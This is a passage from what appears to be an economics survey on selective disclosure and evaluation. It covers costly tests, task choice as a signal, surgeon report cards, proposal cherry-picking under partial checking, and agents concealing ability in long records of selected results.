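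If such tests were free and unlimited, showing any number of passes would prove nothing. A cost per test can change this. Suppose a high-ability agent passes each test 60% of the time and a low-ability agent 40% of the time, agents know their own ability, each test costs 5, and being accepted is worth 100. A low-ability agent needs an average of 2.5 attempts per pass, so each pass costs it 12.5 on average, compared with about 8.3 for a high-ability agent.

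An evaluator can then demand nine passes. Getting them would cost a low-ability agent 112.5 on average, so it does not try. A high-ability agent would spend only 75 and still make a net gain. The evaluator can therefore tell the two apart without learning how many tests either one ran.

The evaluator does need to know the cost of each test. If each test actually costs 4, nine passes cost a low-ability agent only 90 on average, so it will keep trying until it has them, and the nine passes no longer distinguish it from a high-ability agent. A small cost also does little to solve the problem of secret tests after a public one. Dai and colleagues show in their January 2026 draft that their main results still hold when each extra test has a small, known cost.

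### When the evaluator expects more evidence

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games*, found that an evaluator who expects an agent to have more evidence is more sceptical of what the agent shows. In Dye's model, a simple case of this, the more likely an agent was to have a score, the lower the evaluator rated an agent who reported nothing.

In the forecasting example, a high-ability agent that shows all of its 700 results gets 0.69 when the evaluator believes that agents hold up to 1,200. If the evaluator learns that data have become cheaper to collect, and now believes that agents hold up to 2,400, with 1,200 the most common number, the same 700 results get only 0.31. The figure falls because many more low-ability agents could now have produced that record by deleting failures.

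## Choosing which tasks to attempt

Some agents cherry-pick before they have any results, like the researcher who picked the city for a medical trial. A student who takes an easy course and gets an A has not hidden any results, but the grade depends on the choice of course as well as on ability.

### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose that able agents succeed at an easy task 90% of the time and at a hard one 50% of the time. Weak agents succeed 70% and 10% of the time. The two kinds of agent are equally common. If the task had nothing to do with the agent's ability, the evaluator should draw these conclusions:

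| Outcome | Probability if able | Probability if weak | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, success | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| Easy task, failure | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Hard task, success | 50% | 10% | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard task, failure | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The hard task tells the evaluator more overall, with an informativeness of 0.44 against 0.25 for the easy one.

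Now suppose agents know their own ability and choose their own task, and the evaluator can see which task each one chose. Every agent wants the highest possible rating, where a rating is the probability the evaluator assigns to the agent having high ability.

1. If the evaluator used the ratings in the table, an able agent could expect 0.60 on average from the hard task and 0.53 from the easy one. A weak agent could expect 0.40 and 0.47. Able agents would therefore take the hard task and weak agents the easy one.
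2. The evaluator would then know that anyone on the easy task was weak, and would rate them at zero even if they succeeded.
3. Weak agents would therefore move to the hard task too. Once everyone is there, the table's ratings for the hard task are correct, and a weak agent gets 0.40 on average.

This is an equilibrium as long as the evaluator, before seeing the result, would think an agent who chose the easy task had less than about a 0.43 probability of having high ability.

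There is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes the easy task because the evaluator would treat choosing the hard one as a bad sign. That belief is hard to defend, because an able agent would gain by switching to the hard task if the evaluator gave switchers at least a 0.42 chance of high ability, while a weak agent would need at least 0.57. So an evaluator who sees an agent switch has more reason to think the agent is able. In this example, agents never split between the two tasks in equilibrium.

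If the evaluator sees only whether an agent succeeded, and not how difficult the task was, every agent takes the easy task because it offers the better chance of success. A success then raises the probability that an agent has high ability only from 0.50 to 0.56. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that everyone had tried the hard task would put that probability at 0.83 after a success, and at 0.74 on average across agents, when only half of them have high ability.

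### Competition for few places

Competition can make a hard task more attractive, because a success that many rivals share does little to set a candidate apart. Suppose several candidates want one job, and the evaluator hires whoever seems most likely to be able, breaking ties at random. If they all take the easy task, an able candidate gets the job 55% of the time against one rival, 37% against two and 11% against nine. An able candidate who switches to the hard task succeeds half the time, and then gets the job if the evaluator ranks a hard success above an easy one. With nine rivals, even a weak candidate does slightly better by switching, with a 10% chance of getting the job through the hard task compared with 9% through the easy one.

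Rodríguez Barraquer and Tan (2012), in *A Model of Competitive Signaling*, prove a general version of this. Their model allows any number of candidates, and its tasks differ in how strongly success indicates high ability. Under a plausible restriction on what the evaluator believes about unexpected choices, all candidates choosing the most informative task is the only pattern that is an equilibrium at every level of competition.

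This helps the evaluator pick the right candidate, but it can waste work. In the example, 80% of candidates would complete the easy task, but only 30% would complete the hard one. If the finished work has value of its own, society may lose more from the failures than it gains from better hiring. Rodríguez Barraquer and Tan motivate their model with a complaint about academic careers, that young physicists must work on string theory to prove their talent, but they do not test whether the complaint is true.

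Competition can also make agents more cautious. In *Flexibility, Rigidity, and Competitive Experimentation*, Picariello and Rodivilov (2024) consider agents who do not know their own ability and divide their effort between two equally difficult tasks. For example, an agent might have a 70% chance of success if it puts all its effort into one task. If it splits its effort evenly, it might have a 12% chance of succeeding at both tasks, but only a 58% chance of succeeding at one or more. Having no success is worse when an agent has a rival, so competition makes agents more likely to concentrate on a single task.

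### Why the best and the worst may avoid an informative test

In the easy-and-hard example, agents learn nothing from their own results because they already know their ability. *Signalling with Career Concerns* (Chung and Eső, 2007) studies agents who are unsure of theirs, such as an artist at the start of a career. The artist first chooses between two kinds of project, one of which reveals talent more clearly. The market sees the choice and the result, and pays according to the talent it infers. The artist then decides whether to continue in art, where pay will eventually match talent, or to take a job with fixed pay.

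In their numerical example, talent is worth 1 and its absence 0. The clearer project gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, while the other is no better than a coin toss. The fixed job pays 0.5. Artists have different private estimates of how likely they are to be talented.

| Artist's own chance of being talented | Share of artists | Average first payment, clear project | First payment, vague project | Value of what the clear project teaches the artist | Choice |
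|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 15% | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0 | vague |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.08 | clear |
| 2/3 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0 | vague |

Only the middling artists learn anything that could change their plans. Being able to continue in art after a good result and leave after a bad one is worth slightly more to them than the 0.07 they lose on the first payment. The market pays 0.57 for the vague project because that is the average talent of the artists who choose it.

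Chung and Eső prove that whenever agents split between the two options, those who choose the less informative one are at least as able on average as the others. If the market thought them less able, every agent in that group whose prospects were average or better for the group would prefer the more informative option, where they would earn more and learn something. The agents who remained would be worse than the market believed, so the market's belief would be wrong.

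Agents who are almost certain they have no talent also choose the vague option, since they have nothing to learn and want to hide this from the market. The group that chooses it can therefore have the higher average ability only if it also includes some very able agents. An evaluator can't treat avoidance of a demanding test as simple evidence of weakness. Chung and Eső support the prediction only with casual observation of talent markets.

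### Visible work and hidden work

In *Rewarding Idleness* (Canidio and Gall, 2018), a young employee chooses between a complex task and a routine one. Neither the employee nor the employers know how productive the employee is. The complex task succeeds with a probability equal to the employee's productivity, and everyone sees the outcome. The routine task reveals nothing about productivity.

An agent that does not know its own ability cannot expect a test to raise its rating, but may still gain from taking one. Suppose that an agent has a 0.5 chance of being able and can attempt the hard task from the earlier example. After the attempt, its rating will be 0.83 with probability 30% and 0.36 with probability 70%, which averages 0.5. If its future wage equals its rating, but it can always find other work that pays 0.5, attempting the task raises its expected wage to 0.60, because it can take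 the other work if its rating falls to 0.36.

The employer bears the loss if the complex task fails, so employees may attempt it too often. Employers can make the routine task more attractive, for example with bonuses or games rooms. In the model, employees with high expected productivity and weaker career concerns do whichever task is more profitable. Promising employees of middling expected productivity always do the complex task, which is more visible. A third group, whom Canidio and Gall call "hidden gems", have low expected productivity but much to gain from a chance to prove themselves. They would accept a lower wage for that chance, but they have no savings and wages cannot be negative. Their employers therefore steer them away from the complex task when it is unprofitable, and some of their talent goes undiscovered.

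Canidio and Gall cite as support an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants had to take a full day or an evening off each week. The consultants resisted, but later reported better communication and better work for clients. These reports fit the idea that they had been working partly to be seen, although exhaustion would explain the improvement just as well.

Lukyanov, Popov and Lashkery (2025), in *Self-Employment as a Signal*, consider workers who know their own talent. Each period a worker chooses between self-employment, where everyone sees whether the work succeeds, and a job at a firm, which pays a flat wage and keeps individual results private. Workers dislike risk, so the flat wage appeals to all of them, but the more talented have less reason to accept it.

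A one-period example shows how much depends on the firms' inferences. Suppose a worker's talent is their chance of success, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a success pays 1 and that a worker's satisfaction is the square root of the payment.

- Firms that ignore what an application implies offer the average talent of all workers, 0.5. Workers with talent below 0.71 accept, because the square root of 0.5 is 0.71. The average talent of those who accept is only 0.35, so the firms lose money.
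- Firms that allow for who applies can break even at a wage of 0.25. Workers with talent below 0.5 accept, and their average talent is indeed 0.25.

In the second case fewer workers choose hidden work, because applying for it lowers their wage.

In the full model, the public record also affects future wages. A worker whose record is poor enough takes the firm job and stays there, because hidden work adds nothing to the record and so can't change the worker's reputation. Lukyanov and colleagues predict that workers will move into hidden jobs after a run of public failures, and that able workers will seek visible work early, when each result changes their reputation most.

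Choosing visible work is therefore a good sign in this model, while in Chung and Eső's the more revealing option attracts agents who are weaker on average. The results differ because the options have different benefits besides reputation. In this model, workers who expect to fail are the most drawn to hidden work because it offers a safe wage. In Chung and Eső's, a clear test helps agents learn about their own ability, which is most valuable to those in the middle.

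### Hiding an advantage

Agents can also influence how difficult a task seems to have been for them. A student who studied for weeks may claim to have hardly opened a book, so that a good mark looks like talent. *Bidimensional screening with substitutable attributes* (Vravosinos, 2024) studies when agents benefit from doing this and how an evaluator should respond.

Suppose a test score is the sum of talent and training. An applicant can prove any training it admits to, but cannot prove that it had no more. A score of 10 from an applicant who shows 4 units of training implies a talent of 6. If the applicant hides the training and the evaluator believes there was none, the same score implies a talent of 10. Hiding the training helps the applicant if the evaluator cares only about talent. If the evaluator valued training twice as much as talent, the applicant would do better to show it, because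 6 units of talent and 4 of training would be worth 14, compared with 10 for talent alone. In general, agents have a reason to hide training when the evaluator gives talent more weight, relative to training, than the test does.

If an evaluator who wants talent set a higher pass mark for applicants with more training, those applicants would hide their training. Vravosinos shows that when testing is free, the best rule in such cases makes two kinds of error. Suppose the evaluator wants a talent of at least 6, and an applicant's score is their talent plus their training. One applicant has a talent of 7 and 1 unit of training, and scores 8. Another has a talent of 5 and 5 units of training, and scores 10. A pass mark of 9 wrongly rejects the first and wrongly accepts the second. A pass mark of 8 accepts both.

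If testing is costly, the evaluator may accept highly trained applicants without a test. Someone with 10 units of training would pass anyway, so testing them would waste money.

*Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) examines a related choice, in which the hidden quantity is the cost of a task instead of the agent's ability. The agent knows of a measurement that would help the evaluator predict this cost, and can reveal or conceal that the measurement exists. It must decide before learning the measurement's value for any particular task, so it cannot reveal only the convenient values.

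Suppose four kinds of ride are equally common and cost a driver $4, $8, $14 and $16. Each completed ride is worth $19 to the platform, which sets the fare without seeing the driver's cost.

1. With no other information, the platform does best to offer $8 for every ride. The driver refuses the two costliest kinds and makes $4 on the cheapest, an average of $1 per request.
2. If the driver reveals a measurement that identifies the two costliest kinds, the platform pays $16 for those and $8 for the rest. The driver now accepts every ride and makes $1.50 on average.
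3. If the driver reveals a measurement that identifies only the cheapest kind, the platform cuts that fare to $4 and still pays $8 for the others. The driver makes nothing.

Wang and colleagues prove that agents prefer to reveal measurements that clearly separate the hardest tasks from the rest, and to conceal those that clearly separate the easiest. They also find that an agent may do best by revealing a measurement with random noise added, and that this can benefit the evaluator too. An evaluator who has never thought of a measurement cannot be suspicious that it is missing, so unravelling does not force the agent to disclose everything. They apply their model to public data on Uber and Lyft rides.

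### Surgeon report cards

Patients, like tasks, differ in difficulty. Suppose the easy and hard tasks above are operations, and success means the patient survives. A weak surgeon who operates only on easy patients has a survival rate of 70%. An able surgeon whose patients are half easy and half hard has the same rate, so a published list of survival rates would rank them equally. Statisticians can correct for this if they know which patients are hard. The average surgeon would save 80% of the weak surgeon's patients and 55% of the able surgeon's, so the weak surgeon is 10 points below expectation and the able surgeon is 15 points above it.

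In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted in this way, for hospitals and individual surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might still avoid very sick patients. First, surgeons can see signs of danger that are missing from the statisticians' data. Second, if the gap between good and bad surgeons is wider for hard patients, as in the example, weak surgeons can look more like good ones by treating easy patients. Third, outcomes are less predictable for the very sick, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

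Dranove and colleagues used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme. They measured how ill patients had been by hospital spending on each patient in the year before admission, and compared changes in the two states with report cards with changes elsewhere. They did this separately for bypass patients, whom surgeons choose, and for heart attack patients. Report cards should hardly affect who enters hospital with a heart attack, because it is an emergency.

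| Change relative to other states | Bypass patients | All heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness before admission | 3.7% to 5.3% lower | no decline |
| Deaths within a year | about 1 percentage point lower | 0.45 points higher, statistically marginal |

Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths among bypass patients to the choice of healthier patients, but a researcher who looked only at bypass patients would conclude that the report cards had saved lives. Heart-attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before received more bypass operations. Those who had been in hospital received no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties (which widen a blocked artery from inside). This sicker group's rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

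Some of the selection may have been useful. At teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as the better ones, bypass patients were about as ill as before, while at other hospitals they were much healthier. This suggests that very sick patients were moving to better surgeons. But on balance the study found higher costs and worse health in the first few years, though the researchers caution that the long-run effects could be better.

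The main objection is to measuring illness by past hospital spending, which Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) call an idiosyncratic choice in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*. They review studies that used clinical records instead. In New York, the number of bypass patients with an expected death rate of at least 7.5% rose by 73% between 1990 and 1992, while the number of low-risk patients rose by 11%. The average expected death rate stayed at about 3.1% in California from 2003, when reporting began, to 2006, and rose in north-west England after reporting began there.

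These figures are hard to reconcile with widespread avoidance of risky patients. They are not conclusive, because they cover only people who had surgery, not those whom surgeons refused. Hospitals also have a reason to record risk factors more thoroughly once those factors affect their rating, which would make patients look sicker.

Shahian and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of New York heart surgeons admitted refusing at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the report cards. Refusals were more common among less experienced surgeons. Surgeons who dislike report cards may exaggerate the harm, but the pattern fits a study of 57,150 New York patients by Glance and colleagues. According to a summary, *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, they found no sign that high-quality surgeons avoided risky cases, and sicker patients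 were more likely to have a surgeon with good results.

Later evidence on angioplasty is stronger. Joynt and colleagues compared Medicare heart-attack patients in three states that published angioplasty results with those in seven nearby states that did not. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) reports a sample of almost 98,000 patients. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states received angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others, according to NEJM Clinician. But overall death rates were similar, so the study does not show that more angioplasties would have saved lives.

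Another study in the same review, by Waldo and colleagues, did find more deaths. In New York and Massachusetts, heart-attack patients who received angioplasty had 29% lower odds of dying in hospital than similar patients in states without reporting. The odds were 30% higher for patients who did not receive it and 21% higher for all heart-attack patients. As with bypass surgery, the published results covered only patients who received the procedure. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of reporting from other differences between states.

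Doctors still disagree about whether publishing results does more good than harm. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that systematic reviews have found mostly positive effects, possibly including fewer deaths, but that the underlying studies vary widely. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, report both modest improvements in some outcomes and avoidance of high-risk cases. Studies that follow only treated patients cannot settle the question, because a hospital can improve its results either by treating patients better or by turning the sickest away.

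## How suspicion leads evaluators to refuse good proposals

In most of the models so far, the evaluator rates the agent. In many decisions, though, the evaluator has to judge what the agent has picked. A division manager may know of eight possible investments and ask headquarters to approve one. Headquarters wants to know whether this investment is good for the company, and may suspect that the manager chose it because it enlarges the manager's own division.

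*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models this situation. The agent privately sees a set of options, knows what each is worth to both sides, and proposes one. The evaluator accepts it or keeps the status quo. The evaluator can check what the proposal is worth only with some probability, and the agent doesn't know whether the evaluator can check this one.

Here the evaluator is judging the worth of a proposal, not the agent's ability. The evaluator still has to ask why the agent picked this item, and the answer still depends on N, which is now the number of options. But while the results an agent most wants to show reflect well on its ability, the option it most wants may be bad for the evaluator. The evaluator must also accept or refuse a doubtful proposal, and cannot just rate it slightly lower.

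### An example with eight options

In Ali and colleagues' example, each option has a value x. If the evaluator accepts it, the agent gets x and the evaluator gets 2 − x. If not, both get zero. Options below 2 therefore benefit both, while options above 2 benefit only the agent. The values are independent draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so 86% of options are good for both. An evaluator offered a random option should accept it, because the average gain is 1.

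If the evaluator can never check, the agent always proposes the option with the highest x. With N options, the expected value of the highest x is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, which is 1.83 for three options and 2.08 for four. The evaluator therefore accepts when there are up to three options and refuses when there are more.

If the evaluator can always check proposals, harmful ones never pass. The agent then proposes whichever option it likes best among those that benefit both sides, and a larger set of options only makes it more likely that a mutually beneficial one exists.

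Now suppose there are eight options and the evaluator can check one proposal in four. An evaluator who can check accepts anything below 2. An evaluator who can't check has a harder problem, because neither simple policy is stable:

1. Suppose the evaluator accepts every unchecked proposal. A harmful proposal then passes three times in four, so the agent proposes its overall favourite whenever that is worth more than 4/3 as much to it as the best mutually beneficial option. Unchecked proposals then cost the evaluator 0.69 on average, so it should refuse them.
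2. Suppose the evaluator refuses every unchecked proposal. Harmful proposals then never pass, so the agent makes only mutually beneficial ones. Accepting one unchecked would bring the evaluator 0.53 on average, so it should accept.

In equilibrium, the evaluator must therefore accept unchecked proposals some of the time. Call that probability α, and write C for the value of the agent's overall favourite and M for the value of its favourite among the mutually beneficial options. A harmful proposal passes only if the evaluator cannot check it and accepts anyway, so the agent cherry-picks when

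0.75α × C > (0.25 + 0.75α) × M

The evaluator is willing to randomise between accepting and refusing only if both are equally good, which requires the agent to cherry-pick at a specific rate. This happens when α is about 0.17. A harmful proposal then passes 13% of the time and a mutually beneficial one 38% of the time, so the agent cherry-picks only when its favourite option is worth at least about three times as much to it as the best mutually beneficial one.

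The agent proposes something good for both sides in about 84% of cases, yet the evaluator accepts only about 34% of proposals and refuses 62% of the good ones. Refusing this often is rational because the evaluator gains about 0.47 on average from a good proposal but loses about 2.4 from a cherry-picked one, so one bad proposal cancels the gain from five good ones.

### What a binding promise would be worth

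The table compares this equilibrium with two alternatives.

| Arrangement | Agent's payoff | Evaluator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Agent commits to mutually beneficial proposals | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Proposal drawn at random from the eight | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Both sides would gain if the agent could commit to proposing only options that benefit both. They would also gain if the agent let its proposal be drawn at random, since the evaluator has no reason to distrust a random draw. The evaluator likes the random draw best, because an agent that keeps its commitment still picks the mutually beneficial option that benefits the evaluator least.

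The agent could do better still by promising to cherry-pick slightly less often than it does in equilibrium. The evaluator would then gain a little from accepting proposals unchecked, and would accept them all. The agent's payoff would rise to about 1.8, three times what it gets in equilibrium, even though its proposals would be almost the same. But unless the promise could be enforced, the agent would break it, because it would gain by cherry-picking more once the evaluator accepted everything unchecked.

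The evaluator has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to refusing every proposal it cannot check, the agent would stop cherry-picking, the evaluator's payoff would rise from 0.10 to 0.13, and the agent's would fall to 0.37. But once the agent had stopped, the evaluator would want to accept unchecked proposals again.

More checking helps both the evaluator and the agent, up to a point. If the evaluator could check half of all proposals instead of a quarter, both equilibrium payoffs would double. The agent would still cherry-pick in 16% of cases, because the evaluator must remain indifferent between accepting and rejecting unchecked proposals, so the gain comes from the evaluator accepting more often. Once the chance of checking reaches about two-thirds, the evaluator accepts every proposal it can't check, and further checking only hurts the agent.

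These results also limit the case for random choice. The agent prefers a random draw only if the evaluator's chance of checking is below about 37%. Above that, enough of its own proposals pass that it prefers to keep control.

### Larger sets

As the number of options grows, the agent's proposals become almost always good for both sides, but the share that the evaluator accepts falls to 25%. The accepted proposals are exactly the ones the evaluator can check.

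An agent with many options can nearly always find one just below 2, which benefits the evaluator by almost nothing. A harmful option still does the evaluator substantial harm, so accepting unchecked proposals is worthwhile only if harmful ones are extremely rare. The agent's favourite option also gets better for the agent as its options increase. To keep the agent from proposing it, the evaluator has to refuse nearly everything it cannot check.

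The evaluator can still trust the agent somewhat if the agent's possible gain is limited. Suppose no option could be worth more than 4 to the agent. With many options, cherry-picking could then at most double the agent's payoff, so a smaller risk of refusal would deter it. The evaluator would accept about a third of unchecked proposals, and half of all proposals would pass. But the evaluator's payoff would still approach zero, because the proposals it accepted would be worth almost nothing to it.

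### Asking for several options

An evaluator might respond by asking for more than one option. For years, US federal hiring managers chose from three candidates that a central personnel office put forward. Ali and colleagues study a rule of this kind, in which the evaluator cannot check the options and either accepts one at random or refuses them all.

If the evaluator can never check and the agent must offer two options, the agent offers its two favourites. Picking one of them at random lowers the expected x by exactly 1/2 compared with the favourite alone. The evaluator is then willing to accept when there are up to six options, instead of up to three.

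However, when the evaluator can sometimes check, a short menu can reduce agreement. With eight options and a one-in-four chance that the evaluator can check, offering two proposals instead of one lowers the acceptance rate from about a third to about a quarter. An agent with a single proposal has to choose between pleasing an evaluator who can check and exploiting one who can't. With two, it can offer one option that benefits both sides and one that is harmful. An evaluator who can check picks the good option, but one who can't check refuses both rather than gamble.

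The menu still helps the evaluator at every set size the paper reports, from two to ten, because an evaluator who can check finds a good option on the menu more often. The agent gains only when it has between four and seven options.

When the set of options is large, an evaluator who cannot check will accept only if the menu includes at least about 37% of them. The top fraction b of many exponential values averages 1 + ln(1/b), which equals 2 when b is 1/e, or about 0.37. A shortlist of three from a hundred is therefore far too short to restore trust in this example.

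### Agents who are better at finding options

So far the agent has had its options from the start. Ali and colleagues also consider an agent who searches for options, which arrive at random times. The agent decides when to stop searching and which option to propose. Both sides lose from delay because they discount later payoffs.

An agent that finds options quickly can wait for one it likes better. If the options' values to the agent are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the agent proposes the first option above some cutoff, the average proposal is worth the cutoff plus 1 to the agent. An evaluator who cannot check the proposal should therefore accept it only if the cutoff is at most 1.

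Suppose again that the evaluator can check one proposal in four. If three options arrive per unit of time and the discount rate is 1 per unit, the agent proposes the first option worth at least 0.91. The average proposal then leaves the evaluator slightly better off, so the evaluator accepts every proposal it can't check. The payoffs are 0.907 for the agent and 0.097 for the evaluator.

If six options arrive per unit of time, an agent facing a trusting evaluator would raise its cutoff above 1. The evaluator responds by accepting only about a third of unchecked proposals, and the agent settles for a cutoff of 1. Both payoffs fall, to 0.504 and 0.063, even though the agent has become twice as productive, because the extra refusals lower the payoffs more than the faster search raises them.

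### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The trap requires a disagreement about which option is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent and an evaluator who rank the projects identically and disagree only about when to choose none of them. The agent may still distort its advice by recommending a worse project that looks better when recommended. But if the evaluator expects, before hearing the advice, to gain from every project, there is an equilibrium in which it follows the recommendation, and a larger set of projects only helps.

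*The Cherry-Picking Trap* uses historical cases to illustrate its argument, not to test it. One is the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when critics suspected that a clause on collective defence was meant to shift power from Congress to the president. Senators also objected to the treaty's substance, so it is hard to tell how much the suspicion mattered.

The evaluator in the example knows how many options there are and how their values are distributed. Ali and colleagues allow the number to vary, provided the evaluator knows how likely each number is. An agent that happens to have only one option then faces the same suspicion as one with many, much like the honest agents with little data described earlier.

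An evaluator who is wrong about the number of options can do much worse. If they think there are three when there are eight, they will accept every unchecked proposal and lose an average of 0.69 on each. An evaluator who thinks there are eight when there is only one will refuse 83% of unchecked proposals, even though these are worth 1 on average.

*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) does not assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of projects. The evaluator instead wants to limit its worst possible *regret*, the gap between what it gets and what the best available project would have given it. If the agent can propose only one project, the best rule accepts it for certain when it is good enough for the evaluator. Otherwise the rule accepts it with a probability that falls as the agent's own payoff rises, which gives the agent less reason to hide projects the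 evaluator would prefer. The evaluator therefore still refuses some beneficial proposals, even without knowing the distribution.

Guo and Shmaya also find that allowing two proposals reduces the worst-case regret as much as allowing any number. The agent proposes its own choice and, as a fallback, the evaluator's favourite. This result supports short menus much more than the one above, but it assumes that the evaluator can see what every proposed project is worth and can commit to a rule.

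Many agents make proposals to the same evaluator repeatedly rather than just once. In Rantakari's model in *Relational Influence* (2016), a patient agent tells the truth about its projects because the evaluator learns the value of each project it accepts and would stop listening if the agent misled it. But the evaluator never learns the value of a project it refuses, so an evaluator whose suspicion already leads it to refuse two-thirds of proposals would get few chances to find out that the agent deserves more trust.

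Letting the agent propose again after a refusal can help or hurt the evaluator. Mallick and Teoman (2023), in *The Art of Waiting*, find an equilibrium in which the evaluator does as well as if it could commit to a rule, by refusing the agent's favourite project until late in the game. In Li's *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (2023), the evaluator announces in each round which projects it would allow, and a sufficiently patient agent ends up free to choose any project. In both models the evaluator can tell good projects from bad ones, so neither shows what would happen if it couldn't.

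An agent that cannot bind itself to making fair proposals could rely on a reputation for making them, if it had one. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that in a broad class of games, a sufficiently patient player can secure at least the payoff it would get from commitment, even if the players it deals with remember only a few past actions.

But reputation can also make matters worse. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, model how an agent's concern to look good can destroy all the gains from dealing with it. In their motivating example, an honest car mechanic may avoid recommending an expensive repair that a car needs, because dishonest mechanics recommend it too, and customers who foresee this stay away. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, trace the problem to two features: customers can choose not to take part, and anything the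 agent does that would make them want to take part might also look like a sign of bad character. The first feature applies to an evaluator who can refuse proposals. The second may apply too, if a proposal that is good for both sides looks self-serving to an evaluator who cannot check it. Ely and Välimäki show that such losses are avoidable when all parties, not just the agent, care about the long run.

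## Whether a long record of selected results reveals ability

Luck averages out over a long record, so an evaluator who sees a random sample of an agent's results will learn its ability if the record is long enough. In *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, Bird and Frug (2025) ask whether this still holds when the agent chooses which results enter the record.

In their model, the agent gets two results in every period, each a pass or a fail, and must show exactly one. The evaluator knows this rule, so the agent can neither stay silent nor exploit doubt about how many results exist. The agent's ability never changes. An able agent passes with probability θG and a weak agent with a lower probability, θB.

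The agent has a choice only when it holds one pass and one fail, which limits how often it can show a pass.

1. An able agent that wants to look weak shows a fail whenever it has one. It then shows a pass only when both results are passes, which has probability θG².
2. A weak agent that wants to look able shows a pass whenever it has one. It then shows a fail only when both results are fails, so it shows a pass with probability 1 − (1 − θB)², or 2θB − θB².
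3. By varying what it shows in mixed periods, either agent can reach any rate between its own lowest and highest.

The two agents can therefore show passes at the same rate for ever if

θG² ≤ 2θB − θB²

If this condition does not hold, the able agent has a higher pass rate than the weak agent whatever either of them does, so an evaluator who counts passes for long enough can tell them apart.

The condition is simplest when each result matches the agent's true ability with the same probability θ, so that able agents pass with probability θ and weak agents with probability 1 − θ. It then becomes θ² ≤ 1/2, so agents can conceal their ability if θ is at most about 71%.

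At 60% accuracy, an able agent can show passes in anywhere from 36% to 84% of periods, and a weak agent in 16% to 64%. Both could show passes in exactly half of periods if the able agent showed the pass in 29% of its mixed periods (those with one pass and one fail) and the weak agent did so in 71%. At 80% accuracy, the ranges are 64% to 96% and 4% to 36%, which don't overlap, so concealment is impossible. An obstructive agent can still slow the evaluator down, who may need a little over 30 periods to be right 95% of the time, compared with seven if the results shown were chosen at random.

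### More results to choose from

Bird and Frug work out this condition for two results per period. The following extension to n results, of which the agent shows one, is not in their paper. An able agent must show a pass when all n results are passes, which has probability θⁿ. A weak agent must show a fail with the same probability, so concealment is possible when θⁿ is at most 1/2.

| Accuracy of each result | Results per period needed for concealment |
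|---|---|
| 60% | 2 |
| 70% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |

At 80% accuracy, agents choosing from three results narrowly fail to conceal their ability. The able agent has to show a pass at least 51.2% of the time, and the weak agent can show one at most 48.8% of the time. But the evaluator might need about 4,700 periods to be 95% sure of telling these rates apart, so in practice agents can hide their ability almost as well with three results as with four.

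The result is similar for the urns used earlier. With two draws per period, an able agent must show an A at least 20.25% of the time, while a weak agent can show one at most 19% of the time. With three draws, the two can produce records with the same share of each grade.

### Why an able agent would cooperate

A record can hide ability only if able agents withhold some of their passes. Bird and Frug use a model to explain why able agents might do this. In the model, the evaluator accepts or rejects the agent in every period. The agent knows its own ability and wants to be accepted as often as possible.

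With the numbers from Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, 30% of agents are able, and the evaluator accepts any agent who is at least 50% likely to be able. Results are 60% accurate. At first, every agent shows a pass whenever it has one. A pass then multiplies the odds that the agent is able by 0.84/0.64, or 1.31, and a fail multiplies them by 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. Four passes in a row raise the probability that the agent is able from 30% to 56%, so the evaluator accepts.

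From then on, able and weak agents show passes at the same rate, so the probability stays at 0.56 and the evaluator accepts in every later period. An able agent prefers this because informative reports would put its position at risk. It gets two fails in 16% of periods, and showing a single fail would cut its probability from 0.56 to 0.36. It also can't gain by showing extra passes, because the evaluator no longer treats them as evidence.

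The evaluator eventually accepts every able agent, but also many weak ones. At the moment of acceptance, the evaluator's probability that the agent is able is always between 0.50 and 0.57. Since the evaluator's beliefs must average 0.30 across all agents, it permanently accepts between 53% and 60% of them, including at least a third of the weak ones.

The upper figure, 60%, is also the prosecutor's conviction rate, and no pattern of evidence could produce a higher one. Bird and Frug prove that agents can get as close to this limit as they like. This requires a more elaborate equilibrium, in which able agents sometimes withhold a pass before acceptance too, so that the evaluator's belief does not rise above 50%. They are willing to withhold it because reporting a pass at that stage starts a waiting period in which reports carry no information and the evaluator keeps rejecting.

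The limit cannot be reached if the evaluator starts just below the threshold, here between 0.43 and 0.50. Reaching it would require an able agent to withhold a pass that would get it accepted immediately, which the agent would do only if that acceptance might not last.

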